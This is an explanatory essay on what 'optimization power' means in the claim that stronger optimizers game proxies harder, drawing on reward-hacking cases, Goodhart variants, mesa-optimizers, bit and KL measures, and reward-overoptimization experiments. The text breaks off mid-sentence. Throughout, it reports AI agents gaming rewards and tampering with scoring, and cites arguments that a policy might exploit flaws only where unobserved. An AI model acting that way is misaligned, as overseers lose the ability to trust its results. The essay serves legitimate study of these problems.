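# What "optimization power" means in the claim that stronger optimizers game proxies harder

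## What does the claim that stronger optimizers game proxies harder say?

Machine learning works mostly by optimization, in which a procedure changes a system step by step to raise a score. The score is seldom exactly what the designers care about. They may want working software but count passing tests, or want helpful answers but record whether a rater liked them. A measurable score optimized in place of what they want is called a proxy, and what they want is the true objective. Sometimes a system earns a high proxy score through specification gaming, also called reward hacking, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples by then.

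According to a common argument about AI risk, optimizers game proxies more as they get stronger. In the full version of the argument, software bugs, specification gaming and AI systems with harmful goals of their own are the same problem at increasing levels of optimizer strength. If so, people can learn about dangerous future systems by studying small, harmless ones. Whether the argument is right depends on what "stronger" means.

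### The boat race

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known case of gaming in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the goal of CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game, to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and they trained an agent to maximize the score. The agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 percent more than human players, and more than was possible in a normal run of the course.

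The game score is the proxy here, and finishing the race is the true objective. The agent's policy, the rule that turns what is on the screen into actions, is a neural network. Clark and Amodei trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more reward.

Best-of-n is a simpler way to optimize a proxy, and it doesn't change the policy. It draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose the base policy (the policy before any optimization of the score) imitates human players, finishes nearly every race and very occasionally lingers in the lagoon. The highest-scoring of four races is probably a clean run with plenty of targets, but the highest-scoring of a million races by the same network may well be a rare one that went in circles.

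The outcome also depended on the course. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the story in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behavior. They judge that the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or if there had been no lagoon. So a claim about an optimizer's strength has to hold the score and the environment fixed.

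### The argument in premises

A poor learner might never have discovered the lagoon. Krakovna and colleagues make the general point that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good reinforcement learning algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designers meant. One can build the whole continuum claim from this idea. Italics mark each place where the claim refers to strength.

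1. Every practical proxy departs from the true objective somewhere, so some behavior scores well and serves the designers badly.
2. A *stronger* optimizer reaches high-scoring behavior that a weaker one misses.
3. Past some point, the behavior that a *stronger* optimizer reaches is better by the proxy and worse by the true objective.
4. As optimizers become *stronger* still, exploits change in kind, from accidental use of a bug, to a loophole in the score, to deliberate manipulation by a system that pursues a goal.
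5. Bugs, specification gaming and goal-directed misalignment are therefore one phenomenon at increasing optimizer *strength*, and weak systems are evidence about strong ones.

The premise that proxies are imperfect doesn't involve the optimizer's strength. In the premise that stronger optimizers reach more behavior, strength means the range of possibilities a process can find. In the premise that the true objective falls, it means optimization pressure, or how strongly the process selects for the proxy score. In the premise that exploits change in kind, it means the finished system's ability to model its evaluator and plan around it. The conclusion follows only if these three are the same quantity or increase together.

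Krakovna and colleagues count exploiting simulator bugs as specification gaming, as when a simulated robot that was meant to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They see the underlying problem as a false assumption by the designer that an agent can exploit, and a real traffic-routing system could contain similar false assumptions about its own security. They also include reward tampering, where a system interferes with the stored representation of its objective.

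Dharna and colleagues add that similar exploits appear under quite different methods. An evolutionary algorithm produced a six-legged robot that traveled upside down without putting its feet on the ground, and years later a reinforcement learning method produced a humanoid that glided along on its hips. These cases are good evidence that gaming is not limited to one algorithm, but weaker evidence about how optimizer strength affects it. Nobody ranked the two methods by strength, and a collection of surprising cases does not include a count of the unsurprising runs.

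*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the claim that gaming changes in kind. The survey arranges gaming in four levels: a policy may inflate surface features such as length or flattery, give a plausible chain of reasoning without doing the real work behind it, exploit its evaluator's biases, or tamper with the tests and tools around it. The survey ties the climb through these levels to intensifying optimization pressure in one passage and to growing policy capability in another. These are different causes, because a developer can make a policy more capable by pretraining it on more text, without adding any pressure on the proxy.

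Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, extend the argument to goals. They expect that a policy with enough knowledge of its own situation could behave as intended most of the time and exploit flaws only where it predicts that nobody will notice. They also argue that training could produce policies that plan toward misaligned goals in new settings. This part of the argument depends mostly on the policy's knowledge and planning.

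Two of the cases that Dharna and colleagues collected show how much gaming depends on the kind of strength an optimizer has. In the dungeon game NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle several levels down, and added a reward based on a language model's estimates of progress to guide exploration. The agent passed the environment's success check 40 percent of the time, but it did so by staying on the first level and eating a mold that causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle, which satisfied the check. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that better exploration had exposed rarer parts of the game.

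In Minecraft, skill at the intended task seems to have kept an agent from gaming its reward, whereas skill at exploring had led to the earlier exploit. An agent pretrained on a broad set of human videos learned to trigger the reward for an item through an inventory glitch, without making the item. A version pretrained only on the opening minutes of human play, where people reliably craft basic tools, did not learn to do this. The researchers hypothesized that a better grasp of real crafting protected it, because real tools lead to larger rewards and fake ones don't.

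### Three readings of "stronger"

Someone who ranks optimizers by strength may have in mind a single scale, like mass, on which any two optimizers can be compared, however different they are. Extrapolating from boat races to future AI systems requires something close to such a scale, because the two differ in nearly every respect.

A more modest reading treats strength as a partial order, which ranks only some pairs of optimizers. If m₁, …, mₖ are the quantities that plausibly contribute to strength, such as network size or number of training steps, then optimizer A is at least as strong as B when mᵢ(A) ≥ mᵢ(B) for every i. An agent with twice the training of an otherwise identical agent ranks above it. A large network under best-of-four sampling and a small network after ten million training steps can't be ranked, because each exceeds the other on at least one quantity.

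"Optimization power" may also be just a loose name for several quantities. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), for example, defines it as the effective search space of policies open to an agent, which depends on model size, training steps, action space and observation space.

The readings have different implications. If the quantities can vary independently, the partial-order version is true exactly when, for a fixed proxy and environment, raising any one quantity while the others stay fixed never reduces the amount of gaming. A single case where raising one quantity reduces gaming is enough to refute it.

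The single-scale version makes the stronger claim that one number, s, determines G, the amount of gaming. A huge, barely optimized system and a tiny, heavily optimized one must then game equally if they have the same s. People must also be able to measure s without looking at gaming, because calling an optimizer strong for gaming its proxies would make the claim true by definition and useless for prediction.

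If "optimization power" is a loose name for several quantities, each quantity has its own hypothesis and there is no general claim to test. A result about training steps is not evidence about planning until someone shows that the two vary together.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law is the usual explanation for why proxies fail under pressure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind this failure, and Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates them with basketball and height.

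- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors, so a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best one, who is shorter.
- Extremal: at extreme values of the proxy the usual relationship breaks down, as with Robert Wadlow, who was 8 feet 11 inches tall and needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: pushing on something that merely correlates with the goal may leave the goal where it was, as when a person takes up basketball in order to grow taller.
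- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy for its own ends, as when a hopeful player lies about height.

Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the importance of all these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. But the effects respond to power differently. Garrabrant notes that when regressional error is the only effect, the option with the highest proxy score is still the best bet. Harder selection then widens the proxy gap (the proxy score minus the true score, on a common scale), which leads to disappointment, but it does not make the choice worse.

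Extremal failure depends on the amount of selection. Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that typical outputs avoid it, but optimizing too hard produces outputs outside the typical range. Causal failure depends on whether the optimizer intervenes in the world or only picks among existing options.

The adversarial mechanism requires a second agent that can manipulate the proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton experimented on policies that optimize learned reward models. They did not expect to see the adversarial mechanism because their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and they cautioned that their fitted laws may break down once models can use such strategies. So more selection can move a process from regressional to extremal failure, but it creates an adversary only if it happens to produce a policy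 with its own aims.

### Training as an optimizer, and the policy as another

Two things in the boat race might count as the optimizer. The training process adjusted the network toward higher scores, and the finished policy then drove the boat. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argues that people go wrong by using one word for both kinds of thing. A selection process, such as training the boat policy, can construct any candidate, get feedback on it, discard it and try another, and only the final output matters. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile or the policy driving a race, takes one path through the world, and every decision along the way counts.

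This difference affects how objectively optimization can be measured. Demski calls measurement "fairly objective" for a selection process, because the possibilities and the score are explicit and one can compare the output with a random pick. For a controller, Demski calls it "very subjective", because someone has to imagine what else could have happened, choose a baseline for an unoptimized system and perhaps infer the controller's goal.

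*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer more narrowly, as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, though the person who designed it was one. The training process is called the base optimizer, and a trained network that runs its own search is called a mesa-optimizer, whose objective may differ from the one used in training.

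By this test the boat policy may not be an optimizer, because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal algorithm rather than its behavior, and a network of reflexes could circle the lagoon just as well as one that compared plans. Demski objects that the definition leaves out powerful controllers that do no search, such as plants, and that such a system could still be severely misaligned. Demski also concedes that the distinction between selection and control is a rough one. A chess program, for example, is a controller because it has only one game to play, but it works by selection because it searches through many possible moves.

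How strength at one level relates to strength at the other is the subject of a small model by Hubinger and colleagues. They count optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates still in play. Training supplies P bits, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The learned policy supplies x bits of its own in each situation it meets, and training has to spend f(x) bits to produce a policy that can do so. If there are N situations, each of which needs its own behavior, training must spread the remainder over all of them. The total that reaches any one situation is

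(P − f(x)) / N + x.

With the invented values P = 1,000 and f(x) = 20x, the total is 100 − x when N = 10, so the best arrangement has no internal search. When N = 100, the total is 10 + 0.8x, and the best arrangement spends the whole training budget on a policy that searches, with x = 50. The training process is equally strong in both cases, but only the second produces a policy that searches. Hubinger and colleagues call the model a toy with many questionable assumptions, but it is enough to show that the strength of training does not determine the strength of the resulting policy.

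The claim about gaming can therefore be true of the training process but false of a particular policy. Suppose harder training on the CoastRunners score does produce more circling. A policy that plans, and whose internal goal is to finish the race, would still race better with more time to plan.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine the reverse case, in which an agent is rewarded for reaching a door in training mazes where every door is red. If the designers want it to reach doors, the reward is the true objective, so training harder on it does not game a proxy. But the agent may still have learned to plan toward red things. If so, better planning takes it to the wrong place more reliably in mazes with blue doors and red objects. Ngo and colleagues similarly argue that if a policy predicts the results of its actions but has the wrong goal, better predictions can make the outcome worse. Training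 and the trained policy optimize the same proxy only when the policy itself pursues the training reward, which is one possible result of reinforcement learning.

Even a single planner can be strong in one sense and weak in the other. Dharna and colleagues retell a case in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller for the game Doom entirely inside a neural network's simulation of the game. The controller exploited an error in the simulation by learning movements that put out the monsters' fireballs as they formed. It was very good at finding high scores in the simulation, but Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such policies fail in the actual game.

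### The candidate measures

Researchers have no settled measure of optimization power. According to Dovetail's *Optimization*, a reference page on the theory of agents, they don't agree on what optimization is, either formally or intuitively. The page distinguishes how far up an ordering a system climbs, for how long, how fast, how robustly, and how easy the system is to redirect. In debates about AI systems, strength usually means one of the following.

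| Measure | What it counts | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Bits of optimization | How small a fraction of possible outcomes rank at least as high as the one achieved, as a negative base-2 logarithm | Any process, given an ordering and a baseline |
| KL divergence from the base policy | How far the probabilities of different outputs have moved from where they began | The result of training or of best-of-n |
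| Model capacity | The size of the network, usually its parameters | The policy |
| Training steps | Updates to the network | The training process |
| Search | Candidates compared before one is kept, such as n in best-of-n | Selection at the time of use |
| Planning depth | How many steps ahead the system evaluates before it acts | The policy |
| Compute | Arithmetic operations | Training, use or both |

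Some of these can change while others stay the same. For example, going from best-of-4 to best-of-4,000 multiplies search by a thousand without changing capacity or training steps.

Bits are the best candidate for a single scale, because Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed them in *Measuring Optimization Power* for any process that steers toward preferred outcomes. They measure how small a target the process hits relative to the size of the space of possible outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is motivated by the hope that optimization might resemble information, which people can quantify in bits across very different settings. But in the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power*, which began as a search for an agreed definition, one participant judged Yudkowsky's measure to be of little practical use.

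## Can optimization be measured in bits?

Yudkowsky's measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* uses a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and allows ties, and a reference measure, which gives each outcome a weight. When the outcomes are few and distinct, they can all have equal weight.

1. Rank all possible outcomes by the preference ordering.
2. Take the outcome that the process achieved and collect every outcome that ranks at least as high, including that one.
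3. Divide the total weight of this collection by the total weight of all outcomes.
4. Take the base-2 logarithm of the fraction and drop the minus sign.

If x is the outcome achieved and P is the reference measure, scaled so that all the weights add up to 1, then

bits(x) = −log₂ P(outcomes ranked at least as high as x).

Reaching the second-best of eight equally weighted outcomes counts as 2 bits of optimization, because two of the eight are at least as good and 2/8 is 2⁻². Reaching the best counts as 3 bits, and reaching the worst counts as 0. A one-in-a-million result counts as about 20 bits.

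Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the fractions quickly become tiny. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to match a Shakespeare play. With logarithms, bits from independent tasks also add. If a process lands in the top quarter of outcomes on one task and the top eighth on another, random choice would do that well on both 1/32 of the time, so the process scores 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

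### The best of 1,024 draws

Suppose someone runs 1,024 races of the boat game with the base policy and keeps the race with the highest game score. The ordering is the game score, and the reference measure is the base policy's distribution of races. For simplicity, assume that no two races have the same score.

Let F be the fraction of the base policy's races that score at least as high as the one kept. For a single random race, F is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n races, F is the smallest of n such numbers, and its average is 1/(n + 1). With 1,024 races the average is 1/1,025, which corresponds to almost exactly 10 bits. But the average number of bits is somewhat higher, because a lucky batch with a very small F raises the logarithm a lot. The exact average is

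(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / ln 2.

For n = 1,024, the sum in brackets is about 7.51, and dividing by 0.693 gives 10.8 bits. Each doubling of n adds about one bit, so the best of a million races gives about 20.8 bits. The result varies by chance between batches, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 bits for batches of 1,024 races.

With n = 1, the formula gives an average of 1.44 bits, even though a single random race involves no selection. Small scores therefore mean little.

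Optimization is unusually easy to measure in bits for best-of-n. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems, and he treats the measure as an ideal that practical methods approximate.

### What the number depends on

Suppose a program has to print a whole number and scores higher for smaller numbers. It prints 0, the best possible answer. If the printer allows up to ten digits, 0 is one of ten billion possible outcomes and counts as 33 bits of optimization. If the printer allows twenty digits, the same answer counts as 66 bits. The count rises because more worse answers are possible, even though the program did nothing more.

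The number of bits depends on the weights as well as the size of the space. Suppose the boat circles the lagoon in one race, and one in a million races by a policy that imitates humans would score as high. Relative to that policy, the race counts as about 20 bits. Relative to a policy that already circles most of the time and scores as high in half its races, it counts as 1 bit. Random button presses would hardly ever get the boat as far as the lagoon, so relative to them the race might count as hundreds of bits.

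A common reference is what would have happened without the optimizer, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls the default distribution. If an untidy room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy by evening on its own, a robot's tidying it counts as 11 bits of optimization. If a housemate tidies the room every other day, that chance is 1 in 2, and the same work by the robot counts as 1 bit.

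An experimenter can estimate this kind of default by setting up the room several times without the robot. Developers can do the same for a neural network by saving the base policy and running it again. The approach works less well for a person. If a friend is driving someone to the airport, crediting the friend with any steering requires imagining a car that turns at random at every junction, which nobody expects to happen. One has to remove the driver's purpose while keeping everything else the same, and there is no general rule for doing that.

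Newer measures have the same dependence. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) proposes to measure how much a system raises the probability of futures that are unlikely under a passive baseline but still valid under the domain's constraints. Anyone calculating this must first choose the baseline, the criterion of validity, the level of description and the resolution of the observations.

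The preference ordering affects the number of bits just as much. Reversing the ranking of the eight outcomes makes the second-best the second-worst and lowers it from 2 bits to 0.19. The circling race measures 20 bits if races are ranked by game score but 0 bits if they are ranked by finishing time, because a boat that never finishes ties with the worst races.

Any outcome can score the maximum number of bits if the preference ordering is chosen freely enough. Yudkowsky gives the example of 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking string. Some mind might have wanted exactly that string, and would then have hit a target of one in 2³⁰. He argues that we should attribute a preference to a system only if doing so shortens the description of what we observe. Specifying the string takes 30 bits, as many as listing the flips, so the supposed preference explains nothing. "Maximizes the game score"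 is a short description that helps predict thousands of later races.

### Cost, value and solved games

The calculation ignores how many attempts a process made, how long it took and what hardware it used. A commenter on an earlier essay by Yudkowsky objected that if resources don't count, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every option.

In the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power*, a defender of the measure replied that it accounts for the resources a search uses through their effect on the outcome. If people will smash an AI in a year unless it produces something, a ten-year search gains it nothing. This is right for a particular machine with a particular budget, but it means that an algorithm has no score of its own, since exhaustive search run for ten minutes is a different optimizer from exhaustive search run for ten years.

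Yudkowsky treats resource use as part of a separate concept, intelligence, and in the earlier essay he suggests measuring it by dividing optimization power by the resources used. Evolution has produced butterflies, but he calls it stupid by human standards because it needed an ecosystem of millions of species and a vast amount of time. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* lists several definitions of intelligence, including Ray Kurzweil's, which also refers to limited resources such as time. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, leave out the ranking of results and measure only resource use. Their metric for biological intelligence is the base-10 logarithm of a ratio, the resources a random walk uses divided by the resources the organism uses. If a random walk takes 1,024 steps on average to find food and an animal takes ten, the animal scores about 2.

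One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguishes power, which outsiders can observe in what a mind achieves, from effort or pressure, which depends on how the search works and the resources each step uses. Bits measure power in this sense. A skilled driver may score 20 bits in a single race, and a poor driver may get the same score by racing a million times and keeping the best result. The number of bits alone is not enough to tell whether ability or optimization pressure produced the result.

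A second objection is that bits measure how hard a result would be to find by chance, not how good it is. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of an AI that is nothing to fear because its solution, though ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, is only slightly better. Some commenters attributed this to the problem being solved rather than to a flaw in the measure. If solutions have values from 0 to 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99, one bit of optimization gets you to 0.99, and the next hundred bits can add no more than 0.01. The two sides seem to agree on the arithmetic and disagree only about whether a measure of strength should track value.

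In the third objection, a commenter argued that playing checkers now takes no optimization, any more than water needs it to run downhill, because researchers have written a program that provably plays the game correctly from the opening position. Others answered that a known solution can still have taken optimization to produce. Yudkowsky makes a related point about the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did their optimizing once, when they wrote it, but the program has to search again in every game. With random legal moves as the reference, the checkers program scores many bits in each game, but with a copy of itself as the reference, it scores almost none.

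Solutions to problems of very different difficulty can also get the same score. Finding the y that makes x + y equal z takes one subtraction, while finding the true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula can take a long search. If a random guess is equally likely to solve either problem, both solutions get the same number of bits.

### Measures built on expected utility

A preference ordering records which of two outcomes is better, and a utility function also records by how much. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, from a 2024 research camp, describes a definition based only on an ordering as quite limiting. For example, if three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4, reaching the middle one counts as 0.58 bits of optimization and reaching the best counts as 1.58. These figures would be the same if the utilities were 0, 1 and 4.

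The problem gets worse when actions have uncertain results. One natural extension scores an action by the average number of bits across its possible outcomes. An action that guarantees the middle outcome then scores 0.58 bits, while a coin flip between the worst and best outcomes scores 0.79. The measure therefore assigns more optimization to the coin flip, even though its expected utility is 2 and the safe action's is 3.

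*Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews two ways to include utilities in the measure. One replaces the share of probability with the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with utility measured from the worst outcome. In the example, the best outcome contributes 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. Adding an imaginary outcome with a utility of minus one million and a probability of zero raises that score to 1.58 bits, although the real options haven't changed.

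In the other approach, the alignment researcher John Wentworth turns the utility function u into a probability distribution in which each outcome x has a probability proportional to 2 to the power u(x). Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode the actual outcomes with a code designed for that distribution. Each extra unit of expected utility saves one bit, so the safe action beats the coin flip by 1 bit. But utility has no natural unit. Utilities of 0, 30 and 40 describe the same preferences, even between gambles, but they turn the 1-bit advantage into 10 bits.

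Could a better formula avoid all these problems? Six requirements look reasonable for any measure that compares an action with a default:

- small changes in the probabilities or utilities don't make it jump;
- multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves it unchanged;
- adding the same constant to every utility leaves it unchanged;
- it is zero when the action leaves expected utility where it was;
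- it rises whenever expected utility rises;
- a random mixture of two actions gets the corresponding average of their scores.

Only one family of measures meets all six requirements. Each measure in it is the gain in expected utility over the default, divided by a positive scale that can depend on the default and the utility function but not on the action. Such a measure is expected utility in different units, so it offers no separate concept of optimization. Any more informative measure must fail at least one requirement. Yudkowsky's measure fails the requirements on jumps, on zero and on rising with expected utility.

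Scott Garrabrant has proposed dropping the condition on mixtures. Under his measure, an action's score is the smallest change from the default, in KL divergence, that would have achieved at least as much expected utility. An action that changes a great deal for a small gain therefore scores low, because a small change would have been enough.

In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one researcher argues that only agents need utilities, because agents choose between gambles. Natural selection moves a population up an ordering without ever comparing a 70 percent chance of one result with a 60 percent chance of another. This is a fair defense of using an ordering to describe natural selection, but an ordering doesn't measure how much good or harm the result does.

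### How much one observed bit can unlock

Wentworth conjectured that optimization, measured in bits, obeys a conservation law in which each bit of information a system takes in allows it at most one more bit of optimization. He asked for a proof or a disproof. Unlike Yudkowsky, he counted bits by how much an outsider could learn about a system's randomly assigned goal from the outcome it produces. By this measure, a system that can reliably produce any of eight outcomes on request has 3 bits of control.

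The conjecture holds in the simplest case. A fair coin shows 0 or 1, the system picks 0 or 1, and the outcome is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. If the system can't see the coin, both outcomes are equally likely whatever it picks, so it has no control. If it sees the coin before picking, it can produce either outcome, so one bit of observation gives it one bit of control.

A counterexample with a password refutes the general conjecture. Suppose the system submits a million-bit message together with a guess at a random 50-bit password. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message, and otherwise the outcome is 0. A system that hasn't seen the password has about a billionth of a bit of control on average. One that has seen it has a million bits of control, a gain of about 20,000 bits for each bit observed.

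Seeing a single bit can greatly increase a system's control. Suppose the system submits a 1,000-bit number. To go through, the number must be even if a hidden coin lands heads and odd if it lands tails. If the system can't see the coin, it loses half its messages and has about 500 bits of control, but seeing the coin raises that to 999 bits.

These results seem to clash with a theorem in control theory. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, showed that each bit a controller gathers from a system can reduce the system's entropy, or uncertainty, by at most one bit more than a controller could manage without information. Earplugs reduce noise without any information about it, while noise-cancelling headphones listen to the incoming sound and play its inverse. The theorem limits how much the listening can add. The main theorem of their *Information-theoretic approach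 to the study of control systems* states it as

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I,

where ΔH is the reduction in entropy, ΔH_blind is the largest reduction available without observation from any starting distribution, and I is the information that the controller's action shares with the initial state.

The password doesn't violate this bound, because entropy measures how predictable the outcome is, not who chose it. Without the password, the outcome is almost certainly 0, and with the password and a fixed message, it is equally predictable. Observing the password adds almost nothing to the reduction in entropy, but it lets the system choose among an enormous number of outcomes.

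A short piece of information can have a large effect even when nobody has built a mechanism, such as a password lock, to give it one. Specifying the catalyst for making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen takes little information, and the catalyst lets people make fertilizer on an industrial scale. How much effect a bit of information has depends on what the environment lets an agent do with it. If a password protects the file that stores an agent's score, learning the password could change what the agent can do to its proxy far more than a great deal of further practice would.

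### What bits can do for the continuum claim

When the proxy, the environment and the reference measure are fixed, a higher proxy score never corresponds to fewer bits, so bits are the proxy score on a different scale. If "stronger" means "achieves more bits", then a stronger optimizer reaches higher-scoring behavior by definition. The premise that the true objective eventually falls does not follow from this definition and needs separate evidence.

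A race that scores in the top millionth of the base policy's scores counts as 20 bits of optimization, whether or not the course has a lagoon where the boat can circle for points. Even on a single course, a boat that finishes and a boat that circles get the same number of bits if their game scores are equal. So bits alone can't determine the amount of gaming.

Bit counts don't rank optimizers across settings either. Winning 30 independent coin flips counts as 30 bits, while a one-in-a-million exploit of a scoring system counts as about 20. The meaning of a count also depends on the baseline. In a boat game, 20 bits relative to random button presses might describe a boat that barely gets going, while 20 bits relative to expert players might describe a trick that no person has found.

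Within one setup, though, bits are useful. They quantify the selection in best-of-n and show roughly how many draws it takes to find a behavior of known rarity. They also show how high a result ranks on the proxy, but not how good it is on the true objective. An experimenter who measures the true objective separately can plot it against bits of selection and see where, if anywhere, it begins to fall.

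## Does distance from the starting model measure how hard a proxy was optimized?

Yudkowsky's bits rate one outcome at a time. But a language model can answer the same question in many ways, and optimizing it changes how likely each answer is. Researchers therefore usually compare the whole distribution of outputs before and after, and their standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the base policy gives output y the probability π₀(y) and the optimized policy gives it π(y), then

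KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all outputs. Each logarithm records how much more likely an output has become, and the formula averages these logarithms over the outputs that the new policy produces. Natural logarithms give a result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the base policy for the boat game circles the lagoon in 1 percent of races, and a trained policy circles in half of them but is otherwise the same. Circling is now 50 times as likely, and not circling is about half as likely. The KL divergence of the trained policy from the base policy is 0.5 × ln 50 + 0.5 × ln 0.505, or about 1.6 nats. If training continued until the boat always circled, the divergence would be ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Swapping the base and half-circling policies in the formula gives only 0.64 nats, so KL is not a true distance, though people often call it one.

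OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* presents KL divergence from the base policy as a measure of how much optimization someone has done, and its link with Yudkowsky's bits explains why. Suppose a person samples from the base policy until an output lands in a target set that holds 1/1,024 of the probability. The resulting distribution's KL divergence from the base policy is ln 1,024, which is about 6.9 nats, or exactly 10 bits. Yudkowsky's measure also gives 10 bits for a target of that size.

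KL is also convenient because developers can estimate it from the probabilities that the two models assign to sampled outputs, without knowing the true objective. Many already use a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of KL from the reward during training to keep the policy near its starting point.

### Distance under best-of-n

For best-of-n, the KL divergence has a simple formula. Assume that no two outputs have the same proxy score, and let u be the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score lower than a given one. Best-of-n makes that output more likely by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning outputs gives

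KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The best of 1,024 draws is 5.9 nats, or 8.6 bits, from the base policy. The best of 60,000 draws is about 10 nats away, so nearly 60 times as much sampling adds only 4 nats. For the best of 1,024, Yudkowsky's measure gives 10.8 bits on average. The KL figure is lower partly because KL is zero for a single unselected draw.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the true KL. If a model answers yes or no with equal probability and the proxy prefers yes, the winner of many draws is almost always yes. The true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with n.

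It is accurate when the base policy would hardly ever produce the same output twice in n draws. Long answers meet this condition more easily than short ones. At n = 60,000, the condition holds only if every possible answer has a probability well below one in 3.6 billion.

### The gold model experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports the best-known measurements of how a proxy fails as KL grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton wanted to track a true objective while they optimized a proxy for it. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the true objective.

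All the models in the 2022 study belonged to the GPT-3 family. The researchers used the gold model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs of responses to written instructions. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n in some runs and reinforcement learning in others, and scored the results with the gold model.

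In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the base policy's average gold score to zero. The researchers fitted these curves to the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. Both can differ between the two methods. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the peak's KL. Under the second, it returns to that level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. The researchers noted that the second formula probably fails close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite.

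The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new gold scores well. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The researchers attributed the bend mostly to extremal failure, which occurs on answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If the only error had been regressional, with independent, normally distributed noise, a normally distributed gold score would have kept rising.

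Results for individual prompts are much less orderly than the averages. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge", the usual solution, highest. Among 100, its top answer was about a tornado, and the gold model gave that a much lower score. Among 30,000, its top answer was about a pothole, which the gold model scored even higher than the sponge.

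The gold model was itself an imperfect proxy for what people want. Leo Gao wrote that this mismatch, which the experiment leaves out, may account for most of the difficulty.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have seen a similar rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It adds that Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

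### Two sizes of policy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion parameters, first against a proxy of 12 million parameters and then against one of 3 billion. The larger policy began with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. The researchers had thought a larger policy might overoptimize faster.

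They suggested an explanation based on Bayesian inference. Training with a KL penalty has a known ideal result, in which each output's new probability is proportional to

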